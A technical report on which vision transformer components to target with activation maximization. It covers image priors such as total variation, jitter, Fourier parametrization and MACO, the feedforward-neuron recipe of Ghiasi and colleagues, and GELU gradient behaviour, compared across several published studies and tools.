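# Choosing which vision transformer components to target with activation maximization

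## Vision transformers and activation maximization

Activation maximization is a way to find out what a part of a trained neural network responds to. A researcher picks one number that the network computes internally, starts from an image of random noise, and gradually changes the pixels to increase that number while keeping the network's weights fixed. When this works, the noise turns into something a viewer can name, such as fur or gravel, and the same pattern appears in the photographs that produce the highest values. In this report, such an image is called *legible*. When it fails, the result is static that raises the number just as high but contains nothing a viewer can recognize.

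Researchers developed the method on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes information between the vectors through an operation called attention. It computes several different kinds of number, and the choice of which to maximize affects whether the resulting image is legible. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, got recognizable patterns from some kinds and high-frequency noise from others using the same optimization procedure.

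### The forward pass

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard family of vision transformers. The model usually studied is ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with 16×16-pixel patches, which has 12 blocks and about 86 million parameters.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels divides into a grid of 14 by 14 patches. That makes 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values. A learned matrix $E$ maps those values to a vector of 768 numbers, the *patch token*. (The two 768s agree by accident of the model's size. The "Large" model maps the same patch to 1,024 numbers.) In front of the patch tokens the model places one extra learned vector with no patch of its own, the *class token* or CLS. It then adds a learned position embedding to every token, because the tokens would otherwise carry no trace of where each patch lay:

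$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

The result is a table of 197 rows and 768 columns, and it keeps that shape to the end. Each row is the *residual stream* of one token, a running vector to which layers add their outputs. Every block makes two additions, the first from attention and the second from a feedforward layer (also called an MLP):

$$z'_l = z_{l-1} + \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{l-1})), \qquad z_l = z'_l + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_l)), \qquad l = 1,\dots,12$$

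LN (layer normalization) shifts and rescales each token's 768 numbers to mean zero and variance one, then applies a learned scale and offset. It changes only the copy that enters the layer, not the stream itself.

MSA is multi-head self-attention. ViT-B/16 has 12 heads per block, and each head works with vectors of 64 numbers. Write $u_p$ for the normalized vector of token $p$. Head $h$ computes from it a *query*, a *key* and a *value*:

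$$q^h_p = u_pW^h_Q, \qquad k^h_p = u_pW^h_K, \qquad v^h_p = u_pW^h_V$$

The *attention score* between tokens $p$ and $r$ is the scaled dot product of one token's query with the other's key, and a softmax over $r$ turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$s^h_{pr} = \frac{q^h_p \cdot k^h_r}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad A^h_{pr} = \text{softmax}_r(s^h_{pr}), \qquad o^h_p = \sum_r A^h_{pr}\, v^h_r$$

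The last quantity, $o^h_p$, is the *head output*, a weighted sum of values from all 197 tokens. The block concatenates the 12 head outputs (12 × 64 = 768), multiplies them by a projection matrix that mixes the heads, and adds the product to the residual stream.

The feedforward layer then takes the normalized vector of each token, $u'_p$, widens it to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinearity and narrows it back to 768:

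$$h_p = \text{GELU}(W_1u'_p + b_1), \qquad \text{MLP}(u'_p) = W_2h_p + b_2$$

GELU multiplies its input $t$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, so large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged and large negative inputs come out close to zero. A *feedforward neuron* is one of the 3,072 entries of $h_p$. By default, the term refers to the entry's value after GELU.

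The feedforward layer applies the same weights to every token separately, so one patch can affect another only through attention. Dosovitskiy and colleagues therefore describe the feedforward layers as local and the attention layers as global. They also found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image.

After block 12, the model normalizes the class token once more, and a linear layer converts it into class scores, or *logits*. There are 1,000 logits for ImageNet, the photograph collection on which most of these models train or finish training.

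### How many numbers there are to choose from

One block of ViT-B/16, given one 224 by 224 image, computes the following:

| Tensor | Shape | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 197 tokens × 768 | 151,296 |
| Queries | 12 heads × 197 tokens × 64 | 151,296 |
| Keys | 12 heads × 197 tokens × 64 | 151,296 |
| Values | 12 heads × 197 tokens × 64 | 151,296 |
| Attention scores | 12 heads × 197 × 197 tokens | 465,708 |
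| Head outputs | 12 heads × 197 tokens × 64 | 151,296 |
| Feedforward neurons | 197 tokens × 3,072 | 605,184 |

That comes to about 1.8 million candidates per block and nearly 22 million in the whole network, counting the residual stream once per block. The proportions depend on the image size. At 384 by 384 pixels, a resolution that Dosovitskiy and colleagues often used for fine-tuning, the model has a 24 by 24 grid of patches and 577 tokens. The feedforward count then roughly triples to 1,772,544, while the attention scores, which grow with the square of the number of tokens, reach 3,995,148.

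There are fewer distinct targets than these totals suggest, because most entries are the same quantity measured at different tokens. A block has 3,072 feedforward neurons and 768 residual coordinates, each with a value at each of 197 tokens. Attention scores are an exception, since each belongs to a pair of tokens.

Residual stream coordinates also correspond from block to block, unlike neurons. Coordinate 300 in block 6 is the same running sum as in block 5, with a little more added. Neuron 300 in block 5 and neuron 300 in block 6 have separate weights, so sharing an index doesn't make them related.

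### Climbing the gradient

Erhan and colleagues proposed activation maximization in 2009, and the core method has hardly changed since. To maximize the activation of feedforward neuron 300 in block 5, summed over all tokens, for example, the procedure is as follows.

1. Fill an image with random noise. At 224 by 224 pixels in three colours that is 150,528 values.
2. Run the image through blocks 1 to 5, read the neuron's value at each token and add the values up. Call the total $J$.
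3. Backpropagate from $J$ to the image, which gives the derivative of $J$ with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move each pixel value a small step in the direction that raises $J$, so that $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\partial J/\partial x$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new image.

Training a network uses the same method, except that the image stays fixed and the weights change. The number of steps varies widely between papers. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000 for every image. The problem is non-convex, so the optimization ends at a local maximum or when the steps run out, and different starting noise can produce a different image. Blocks 6 to 12 play no part in this example, so the image can show what raises the neuron's activation but not what the rest of the network does with it.

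An alternative is to search a large set of photographs for those that activate the neuron most, and most studies do this too. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which set the pattern for later work, makes the case for optimization, which separates what causes an activation from what merely tends to accompany it. If a neuron's top photographs all show dogs on lawns, you can't tell from them whether the neuron is responding to the dogs or the grass.

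Olah and colleagues studied GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, and wrote its activations as `layer[x,y,z]`, where `x` and `y` give a position in the image and `z` gives a channel. A channel is the output of one filter at every position. The *neuron objective* maximizes a single entry, `layer[x,y,z]`, so the optimized pattern forms around one spot. The *channel objective* maximizes the whole channel, `layer[:,:,z]`, and tends to cover the image with the pattern. Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of their pictures.

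The distinction carries over to a ViT quite well, at least for the feedforward layer. *Transformer and Mixer Features*, a web page that works through the procedure on several ViTs, compares this layer to a convolution because it uses the same weights at every patch, much as a convolution applies one kernel across the whole image. But a neuron early in a convolutional network receives input from a small window of pixels, whereas attention can connect a ViT token to the entire image from the first block on. A convolutional layer also has nothing that corresponds to a query, a key or an attention score, so the older work offers no guidance on whether to maximize one of those.

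A single formula covers all these cases:

$$J(x) = \sum_{p} w_p\, a_{l,p,i}(x) \;-\; \lambda R(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $a$ is one of the tensors in the table above, $l$ is the block, $p$ runs over tokens, and $i$ is an index within the tensor, such as the number of a neuron. The weight $w_p$ is how much token $p$ counts. Setting all the weights to one gives the counterpart of the channel objective, and setting all but one to zero gives the counterpart of the neuron objective. $R$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ is its strength. For an attention score, $p$ is the token that supplies the query, and $i$ specifies both the head and the token that supplies the key.

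Choosing a target means choosing $a$, $l$, $i$ and $w$. The choice of $a$ is easy to overlook because similar descriptions can refer to different tensors. Zhu and Cangelosi maximize "hidden dimensions" of ViT-B/16 summed over tokens, and Ghiasi and colleagues maximize "features" of ViT-B/16 summed over patches. The hidden dimensions are coordinates of the 768-wide hidden state between layers, while the features are mostly feedforward neurons after GELU, so the tensor differs even where $l$, $i$ and $w$ agree.

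### Why the plain method gives noise

With $\lambda = 0$ and no other precautions, the procedure above nearly always ends in high-frequency static, and it does so in convolutional networks as well as in ViTs. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose each pixel value may move by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. To first order, the best move pushes every value in the direction of its own derivative and raises the objective by

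$$\epsilon \sum_{j=1}^{150{,}528} \left| \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j} \right|$$

A sum with that many terms can be large even when $\epsilon$ is too small to see. No term favours similar values in neighbouring pixels, although neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. Adversarial examples, which are images with imperceptible changes that make a classifier go wrong, exploit the same effect. Olah and colleagues think the two phenomena are closely related.

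That explains why static is allowed, but not why the gradient favours it. Olah and colleagues said they did not fully understand the reason, but they suspected layers that shrink the image by skipping positions (strided convolutions) or by pooling neighbouring values. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a toy example in which a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a 16 by 16 image two pixels at a time, so each pixel meets exactly one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore +1 at three pixels of every 2 by 2 square and −1 at the fourth, which makes a regular speckle whatever the image contains. In a real network, ResNet50, *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found that the high-frequency share of the gradient jumps at each max-pooling step, and that average pooling produces much less high-frequency content.

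A plain ViT's only strided convolution is its patch embedding, since cutting the image into patches and multiplying each by $E$ amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16 pixels. There is no pooling between the blocks, which might make the gradients cleaner. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested the effect of the patch embedding by training ViTs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, with and without separate embedding weights for each patch. In every pair, the model with separate weights had adversarial perturbations of lower frequency. This suggests that the patch embedding may also contribute to high-frequency patterns in activation maximization, but the evidence is indirect because the models were small and the experiment measured perturbations of existing images.

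The chain rule shows what the embedding does to the gradient. For the pixels of patch $p$,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_p} = g_pE^{\top}$$

where $g_p$ is the derivative with respect to that patch's starting token. Every patch thus receives a mixture of the same 768 pixel patterns, the columns of $E$, and the proportions of the mixture vary freely from one patch to the next. No term makes the mixtures join up at the borders, so seams can form along the 16-pixel grid.

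Ghiasi and colleagues also found that removing the high frequencies from ImageNet photographs reduced the accuracy of ViTs much less than that of ResNets. This only appears to conflict with the fine detail that fills images optimized for ViTs, because the two findings concern different inputs. Accuracy on blurred photographs measures what the network relies on to classify photographs, while gradient ascent soon produces images unlike photographs and can use any sensitivity the network has.

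### Image priors

The remedy is an *image prior*, which is a penalty, a random transformation or a way of encoding the image that steers the search towards natural image statistics. Almost every legible picture of a ViT's internals depends on one to some extent.

**Total variation** is the most direct kind. It puts into $R(x)$ the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels,

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

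so that static becomes expensive. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both also penalize real edges, which are high-frequency features too.

**Jitter** shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each forward pass, so a pattern survives only if it still raises the target after the shift. Olah and colleagues shifted by up to 16 pixels, rescaled by up to 5 percent, rotated by up to 5 degrees and then shifted again by up to 8 pixels. In a ViT, the shift also moves the image relative to the patch grid. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies that grid as a source of aliasing and counters it by averaging a fixed model's predictions over several grid offsets. Jitter plausibly averages gradients in a similar way. A seam that lines up with a patch boundary at one offset falls inside a patch at another, and its contributions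 tend to cancel over many steps.

**Added noise** works on a similar principle. If each forward pass sees $x + \epsilon$ with fresh random $\epsilon$, the search maximizes the average of $J$ over a small neighbourhood of $x$. This favours broad shapes, for which noise lowers $J$ only slightly, over patterns that depend on exact pixel values. Ghiasi and colleagues combine noise with total variation, jitter and random colour shifts.

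**Fourier parametrization** keeps the same objective but optimizes the image's frequency components $z$ instead of its pixels. An inverse Fourier transform recovers the pixels, $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot s)$, where the fixed factors $s$ give low frequencies more weight. Steps in $z$ therefore produce smooth, large-scale changes in $x$ sooner than fine ones. Olah and colleagues, who introduced this for feature visualization and also decorrelated the colour channels, could not tell whether it only speeds up the optimization or leads it to different maxima.

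The factors $s$ matter more than the Fourier transform. Without rescaling, the transform only rotates the coordinates (up to a constant), and plain gradient ascent takes the same path in rotated coordinates as in the original ones. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier form itself with suppressing high frequencies, but their published algorithm uses plain gradient ascent without these factors. If their images are cleaner than pixel-space ones, the more likely cause is the random shifts, scalings and rotations in the same algorithm, or rescaling in their code that the published version omits.

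Even the full recipe falls short on ViTs. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make ten images for each of a ViT's 1,000 ImageNet class scores, then averaged the images' frequency spectra. The images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. They did not see this in older convolutional networks such as VGG. They suggest that boosting low frequencies is no longer enough in deep models, and high frequencies eventually get through.

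Their answer, **MACO**, turns the preference into a hard constraint. Each frequency component of an image is a complex number $re^{i\varphi}$. The magnitude $r$ gives the strength of that frequency and the phase $\varphi$ gives its alignment, and experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO computes the average magnitude of every frequency over ImageNet once and then never changes it. The search adjusts only the phases:

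$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[J\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\varphi}))\big)\big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

Here $J$ has no penalty term because the constraint replaces it. The transformation $\tau$ adds uniform noise between -0.1 and 0.1 and enlarges a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average. The run takes 256 steps. At every step, the image before transformation has exactly the spectrum of an average photograph, so static cannot build up by gaining energy.

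MACO's magnitude constraint improved on the Fourier method's FID only in combination with random crops and noise. FID measures the distance between the optimized images and natural ones, so lower is better. Fel and colleagues removed the parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT, a ViT that accepts several patch sizes, with class scores as targets. Full MACO scored 211.0, and it scored 324.5 without the crops, the noise and its transparency mask (a display step that fades out unimportant regions). The Fourier method scored 259.0 with its random transformations and 312.5 without them. On a second measure, the constraint alone came out slightly ahead of bare Fourier parametrization. As the parts of MACO were removed, the class score rose from 5.12 to 11.7, which suggests that the prior lowers activation and that the images that activate a target most are the least natural.

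*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) shows that on large ViTs, both MACO and the Fourier method still fill the image with repeated copies of a motif. Instead of maximizing an activation, it adjusts the image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs. Other methods search only among images that a generative model can produce. Both approaches give more realistic pictures, but some of the realism comes from the photographs or the generator, which weakens the link between the picture and the target. This is a serious drawback when comparing targets, because an index that encodes nothing in particular could still produce an image that looks like a photograph. MACO has a milder form of this problem, since it gives every image a natural spectrum regardless of what the target responds to.

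## Feedforward neurons as targets

Ghiasi and colleagues established the feedforward neuron as the usual target in December 2022. They knew of no earlier attempt to visualize a ViT's internal features directly. They first targeted the queries, keys and values of ViT-B/16, but these gave the noisy images mentioned above, so they moved on to the feedforward layers of all 12 blocks. Later projects have reused both the target and the code.

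### The recipe

The target is one neuron in one block, measured after GELU and added up over the patches. In the notation of the general formula above, $a$ is the feedforward tensor $h$, every patch has weight one, and $R$ is total variation. At each step the procedure makes eight copies of the current image, alters each copy at random, and climbs the gradient of the total:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_{k=1}^{8} \Big[ \sum_p h_{l,p,i}(\tau_k(x)) \;-\; \lambda\, TV(\tau_k(x)) \Big]$$

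Here $\tau_k$ is the alteration of copy $k$, which consists of jitter, then a colour shift, then added noise. Ghiasi and colleagues print a plus sign in front of $\lambda TV$, although they describe the term as a penalty and list a positive $\lambda$. In a maximization, a plus sign would favour noisy images. Most likely, their code minimizes $\lambda TV$ minus the target, which is equivalent to the formula above, and they kept the plus sign when they rewrote the problem as a maximization. Anyone implementing the method from the paper needs the minus sign.

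The appendix gives these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimizer | Adam, with β = (0.5, 0.99) |
| Steps | 400 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, falling to 0 along a cosine curve |
| Copies per step | 8, with new random alterations each time |
| Jitter | up to 32 pixels in each direction |
| Colour shift | pixel values multiplied by a factor between 0.37 and 2.72, then each colour channel shifted by between −1 and 1 |
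| Gaussian noise | standard deviation falling linearly from 0.5 to 0 |
| Total variation weight $\lambda$ | 0.00005 |

The main text gives the noise a fixed standard deviation of 1, which contradicts the appendix. The appendix is more reliable because it describes what the experiments used. The paper's name for this step, "Gaussian smoothing", is misleading because the step adds noise to the image rather than blurring it.

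The colour shift and the use of several altered copies come from the same group's earlier paper, *Plug-In Inversion*. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues found a set of random alterations that let them produce images of a given class from classifiers with many different architectures, without tuning a penalty for each one. The 2022 recipe restores a weak penalty. Unit-variance noise on a 224 by 224 image has a total variation of about 338,000, summed over all neighbouring pairs, so the penalty lowers the objective by about 17, while a neuron with a value of 1 at all 196 patches raises it by 196.

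That comparison depends on the scale of the target. If a different tensor had values ten times smaller, the same $\lambda$ would act like a penalty ten times stronger. Adam doesn't correct for this. It adjusts the step for each pixel value according to the recent size of its gradient, so multiplying the whole objective by a constant has almost no effect, but changing the scale of the target alone still changes its balance with the penalty. Ghiasi and colleagues list a single $\lambda$, so differences in scale could explain some of the difference they saw between tensors.

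The noise also changes how the penalty works. In the formula, total variation applies to the altered copies, noise included. Take two neighbouring pixel values that differ by $d$, each with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Leaving the colour shift aside, the average force pulling them together is a fraction

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1$$

of its full strength, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. For $d = 0.1$ this is 11 percent at the start, 43 percent at step 300 and 100 percent at the end. Early in the run, then, the penalty hardly touches small differences, and the noise does most of the work of discouraging fine detail. As the noise fades, the penalty takes over.

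A jitter of 32 pixels is two patches in ViT-B/16, and twice the largest single shift that Olah and colleagues used on GoogLeNet. The objective can still work with this much jitter because it sums over all patches with equal weight. A patch of fur that moves two places to the left raises the sum just as much as before, except near the border.

Ghiasi and colleagues define the sum as running over all patches but don't specify whether the class token counts as one. Elsewhere they describe it as something the transformer treats like every other patch. At 224 by 224 pixels, the class token would be one of 197 terms, so including it would hardly matter for a neuron that is active across much of the image, but it could matter for one that is active mainly at the class token.

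Generating one image required 3,200 forward and backward passes and took at most 90 seconds on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. ViT-B/16 has 36,864 feedforward neurons, so generating an image for every one would take up to 38 days on one card. That helps explain why everyone who uses the method looks at only a sample of neurons.

### What the images showed

Ghiasi and colleagues set each optimized image beside the ImageNet photographs that most activate the same neuron. They also plotted a *patch activation map*, a grid showing how strongly the neuron responds at each patch of a photograph. Their main example is a layer 5 neuron whose optimized image looks like gravel. The validation photograph that activates it most shows a lizard on a pebbly road. The map is bright on almost all the rocky patches and dark on the lizard, although from the photograph alone you would probably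 guess that the neuron detects lizards.

A neuron in layer 6 gave a similar result. Its optimized image suggests grass and snow, and the photograph that activates it most shows a wolf standing in both. The neuron is active on the background and inactive on every patch that contains part of the wolf. In both cases, the activation map on a real photograph supports what the optimized image suggested. This is better evidence than the optimized image alone, because the prior doesn't affect the map.

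The patterns also become more complex with depth, as they do in convolutional networks. For ViT-B/32, which uses 32-by-32-pixel patches, Ghiasi and colleagues show textures from layers 5 and 6, parts of objects from layer 7, and whole objects from layers 9 and 10. Earlier layers produce edges and simpler textures.

Ghiasi and colleagues seem to have chosen these examples from roughly the first sixty of the 3,072 neurons in each layer. They label twelve neurons by number in their two main displays of feedforward features, and all twelve numbers lie between 2 and 58. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so the first sixty are as good as a random sample, and choosing from them is much less selective than searching the whole layer for the best pictures. But they don't report how many of the sixty gave a legible image, and they judged feedforward features "significantly more interpretable"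 by inspection rather than measurement.

The appendix extends the method to other architectures, for a total of 38 models:

| Family | Models |
|---|---|
| ViT | 2 |
| DeiT | 6 |
| CoaT | 5 |
| ConViT | 3 |
| PiT | 6 |
| Swin | 10 |
| Twins | 6 |

Just over thirty of these models appear in the picture captions, so a few have no pictures. DeiT keeps the ViT design and changes the training, but some of the others change the design itself. Swin, for example, restricts attention to local windows and merges neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper.

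This breadth makes it unlikely that legible feedforward neurons are peculiar to one set of weights. It is weaker evidence that feedforward neurons are better targets than other components, because the published failures on queries, keys and values come from the ViT. For the other families, the appendix shows only that feedforward features can produce pictures.

Ghiasi and colleagues also applied the recipe to CLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions. For one neuron in layer 10 of a CLIP model, the optimized image resembles skulls beside tombstones. The photographs that activate the neuron most include ones of bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons, which have little in common visually, and Ghiasi and colleagues interpret the neuron as responding to morbidity. The optimized image alone would have suggested a narrower interpretation, perhaps that the neuron detects graveyards.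 Gradient ascent stops at one maximum, so even a legible image may show only one of the things that activate a neuron.

### Before GELU, after GELU, or after the second linear map

A feedforward layer has three points where activations can be measured, and people sometimes use "MLP neuron" for all of them. If $t$ is a neuron's value before GELU, its value after GELU is $h = \text{GELU}(t)$.

| Place | Quantity at one token | Numbers per token in ViT-B/16 |
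|---|---|---|
| Before GELU | one entry of $W_1u' + b_1$ | 3,072 |
| After GELU | one entry of $h$ | 3,072 |
| After the second linear map | one entry of $W_2h + b_2$ | 768 |

At a single token, the image with the highest $t$ also has the highest $h$, provided that some image can bring $t$ above zero, because GELU increases everywhere above about −0.75. Choosing between $t$ and $h$ as the target affects only the path gradient ascent takes, and therefore whether it reaches that image.

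When summed over many tokens, a neuron's values before and after GELU can rank images differently. Suppose one image gives the neuron pre-GELU values of 4 and −4 at two patches, and another gives it 1 and 1. The second image has the higher sum before GELU (2 versus 0), but the first has the higher sum after GELU (about 4.0 versus 1.7). Strongly negative patches lower the pre-GELU sum, so maximizing it pushes the pattern to spread across the whole image. These patches barely change the post-GELU sum, so maximizing that allows the pattern to occupy only part of the image.

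The rest of the network receives the value after GELU. Raising the pre-GELU sum $t$ from −6 to −2 changes the neuron's output by less than 0.05. This is a reason to prefer the post-GELU value as a definition of what the neuron detects, and Ghiasi and colleagues use it unless they state otherwise.

Other work seems to target feedforward neurons before GELU. Ottlik's *Further Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision Models*, a set of slides on the small DeiT-S/16 model, describes the targets as "fc outputs", meaning the outputs of a fully connected layer. One slide lists activations of −2.4609 and −1.5889 for a neuron in the first block. GELU never gives a value below about −0.17, so these cannot be GELU outputs. They could come from the second linear map, but Ottlik explains the choice by saying that the target has a *privileged basis*, a coordinate system in which individual coordinates can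 be expected to mean something, and that description fits the widened layer much better.

The output of the second linear map is a different sort of target. Its $j$-th entry is a weighted sum of all 3,072 neurons, and its derivative with respect to the pre-GELU value of neuron $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, (W_2h + b_2)_j}{\partial t_i} = (W_2)_{ji}\, \text{GELU}'(t_i)$$

Gradient ascent on one entry of the feedforward layer's 768-entry output raises active neurons that have positive weights to that entry and lowers active neurons that have negative ones. If neuron 300 detects gravel and neuron 301 detects fur, and both have large positive weights, the optimized image may contain either or both. The layer adds these 768 entries to the residual stream, so targeting one of them maximizes part of the update to a patch token rather than a single neuron's activation.

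Even so, targeting the MLP's output layer can give recognizable images. *Transformer and Mixer Features* does this in ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/16, and its images show repeating patterns in early layers and more abstract ones in later layers. It also calls these targets "block outputs", so it is unclear whether they include the residual stream to which the MLP's output is added.

The procedure there is closely related to that of Ghiasi and colleagues, though it looks different. It reduces $|C - z|$, where $z$ is the target's value and $C$ is a large constant. As long as $z$ is below $C$, the derivative of $|C - z|$ with respect to $z$ is −1, so this is ordinary gradient ascent on $z$. Blurring and jitter serve as the prior. The pictures are relevant here because they come from vectors of 768 or 1,024 numbers rather than from the widened layer, although nobody has compared the two locations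 with everything else held fixed.

### The gradient of a silent neuron

Reading after GELU has a possible drawback. What follows is a calculation from the formula, not an experimental result. The derivative of GELU is

$$\text{GELU}'(t) = \Phi(t) + t\,\varphi(t)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Some values are:

| $t$ | GELU$(t)$ | GELU$'(t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.004 | −0.012 |
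| −2 | −0.046 | −0.085 |
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.083 |
| −0.75 | −0.170 | about 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| 2 | 1.954 | 1.085 |

GELU's derivative is negative when its input $t$ is below about −0.75. If a neuron starts at $t = -1$, gradient ascent on its post-GELU value therefore lowers $t$. At $t = -2$ the value has risen from −0.159 to −0.046, but the neuron is further from being active than when the search began. The search can gain at most 0.17 per token this way, and the gradient almost vanishes as $t$ keeps falling. At $t = -5$ the derivative is about −0.000007.

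In the summed objective, each token's contribution to the image gradient has $\text{GELU}'(t_p)$ as a factor:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = \sum_p \text{GELU}'(t_p)\, \frac{\partial t_p}{\partial x}$$

A token at $t = 1$ has 13 times the weight of a token at $t = -1$. If all tokens depended equally on the same pixels, 14 active patches would balance 182 silent ones. In practice, a patch's pixels usually affect its own token most, so the pixels of a silent patch mainly follow that patch's gradient, which points the wrong way. Adam makes this worse because it rescales the steps, so a pixel value with a consistently small negative gradient moves about as far per step as one with a consistently large positive gradient.

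Random alterations help to prevent this. Suppose that jitter, colour shifts and noise together make a token's $t$ vary with a normal distribution of mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The average derivative is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{GELU}'(t)\big] = \Phi(u) + \frac{u\,\varphi(u)}{1+s^2}, \qquad u = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

With $s = 1$ and $m = -1$ this comes to +0.13, so on average the search goes the right way. The average now turns negative when $m$ falls below about −1.7, rather than −0.75. The search would still go the wrong way for neurons that are below −1.7 on nearly every altered copy. How many neurons this affects depends on the spread of $t$ for noise images in a trained ViT, which Ghiasi and colleagues don't report. Their legible images show that the problem doesn't stop the search from working for the neurons they display, but they would have been unlikely to display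 a neuron that never became active.

CLIP models from OpenAI use an approximation of GELU called QuickGELU, which OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmselfsup.models.utils.clip* defines as $t$ times the logistic sigmoid of $1.702t$. Its derivative, like GELU's, is 0.5 at zero and negative below about −0.75, so almost the same calculation applies.

There is no direct evidence that this happens in ViTs. The closest is a study by Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) of how vision models keep images from expressing a feature. They observe that standard interpretability tools don't suit this kind of inhibition, because ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently. ReLU sets every negative input to zero, so an inactive ReLU neuron gives no gradient, whereas an inactive GELU neuron can give a small gradient in the wrong direction.

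*CLIP DeepDream* (zer0int, 2024), a program that amplifies CLIP neurons in a photograph, splits the enlarged picture into four tiles. According to its documentation, a tile may turn out blurry if it contains nothing for the features to build on. This may be because silent neurons give almost no useful gradient, so the smoothing dominates, but a weak gradient with the correct sign would produce the same blur.

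The problem would be easy to detect, because a search that fails in this way ends with a post-GELU sum close to zero instead of a large positive one. A researcher who sees this can run the first steps on the pre-GELU value, whose derivative is 1 everywhere, and switch to the post-GELU value once the neuron is active. Starting from a photograph that already activates the neuron should work too, although the photograph then influences the result.

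### Results from other models and code

Ottlik's slides are the most detailed independent account of feedforward targets. DeiT-S/16 has the same architecture as a ViT, but its patch tokens have 384 numbers, half as many as those of ViT-B/16. Plain optimization gave poor results, so Ottlik used a Fourier parametrization and changed the other settings customary for convolutional networks. The ViT needed fewer random transformations. Its earlier layers needed fewer still, along with more L2 regularization, which in this setting normally penalizes large pixel values.

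The advice to use fewer transformations seems to conflict with the heavy jitter in Ghiasi and colleagues' recipe, but the difference in objectives may explain this. Ottlik optimized many neurons at one patch at a time, so a 32-pixel shift would move the pattern off the patch where the activation is measured. Ghiasi and colleagues avoid this problem by summing over patches. Ottlik's Fourier parametrization also suppresses some of the fine detail that Ghiasi and colleagues use jitter and noise to suppress. Neither source tests these settings separately, so tuning the amount of jitter to the objective is safer than adopting either rule for ViTs in general.

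Ottlik generated several thousand images for the first five feedforward layers (0 to 4 in the slides) and examined a portion of them. Layer 0 gave general textures, solid colours and odd neon patterns, often with black or white corners. Layer 1 gave much more coherent textures, including dots and oriented lines. Faces began to appear in layer 2. Layer 3 had clearer faces, many eyes, and a neuron that Ottlik tentatively labels as chefs and other people.

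In several cases Ottlik added a *diversity* term, which pushes several images for the same neuron to differ from one another. This helps check whether one image captures everything that activates the neuron. The term worked better in layer 3 than in layer 0, where it often just added black or white noise. For one layer 0 neuron, whose optimized image combined blue with a brownish yellow, Ottlik also measured the activations on a few test images. The neuron seemed to respond more to the blue. Ottlik calls this test naive in the slides, but it illustrates a general limitation of optimized images, which can include a pattern without showing how much it contributes to the activation.

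Both sources find that features become more complex with depth, but they put the stages at different depths. Ottlik reports faces in the third and fourth of twelve blocks, while Ghiasi and colleagues still show textures in layers 5 and 6 of ViT-B/32. The models, priors and selections all differ, and a layer with some face neurons can also contain many texture neurons. The progression is better read as a change in the mix of features than as a series of stages at fixed depths.

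In *CLIP-ViT-Visualization*, zer0int (2024) adapted the code of Ghiasi and colleagues to all of OpenAI's CLIP vision transformers, with options for visualizing one feature or several at once. The documentation for the same programmer's *CLIP DeepDream* identifies the features of the ViT-L/14 model as the 4,096 numbers in the widened part of each feedforward layer, which makes 98,304 neurons across 24 blocks. This description does not specify whether the program reads the numbers before or after QuickGELU.

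*CLIP DeepDream* starts from a photograph and picks the neurons that the photograph activates most strongly, so the gradient already points the right way when the search begins. zer0int reports lines and zigzags in the first layers, then textures and increasingly complex concepts. In the documentation, zer0int describes the results from the layers nearest the output as "a noisy mess of many many things" and recommends layers 12 to 19 of 24 for attractive pictures. The earlier accounts also describe features becoming more complex with depth, but Ghiasi and colleagues show objects in the final layers. The recommendation reflects one programmer's taste, and amplifying several neurons in a photograph is a different task from finding an image for one neuron. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that the deepest neurons give the clearest images.

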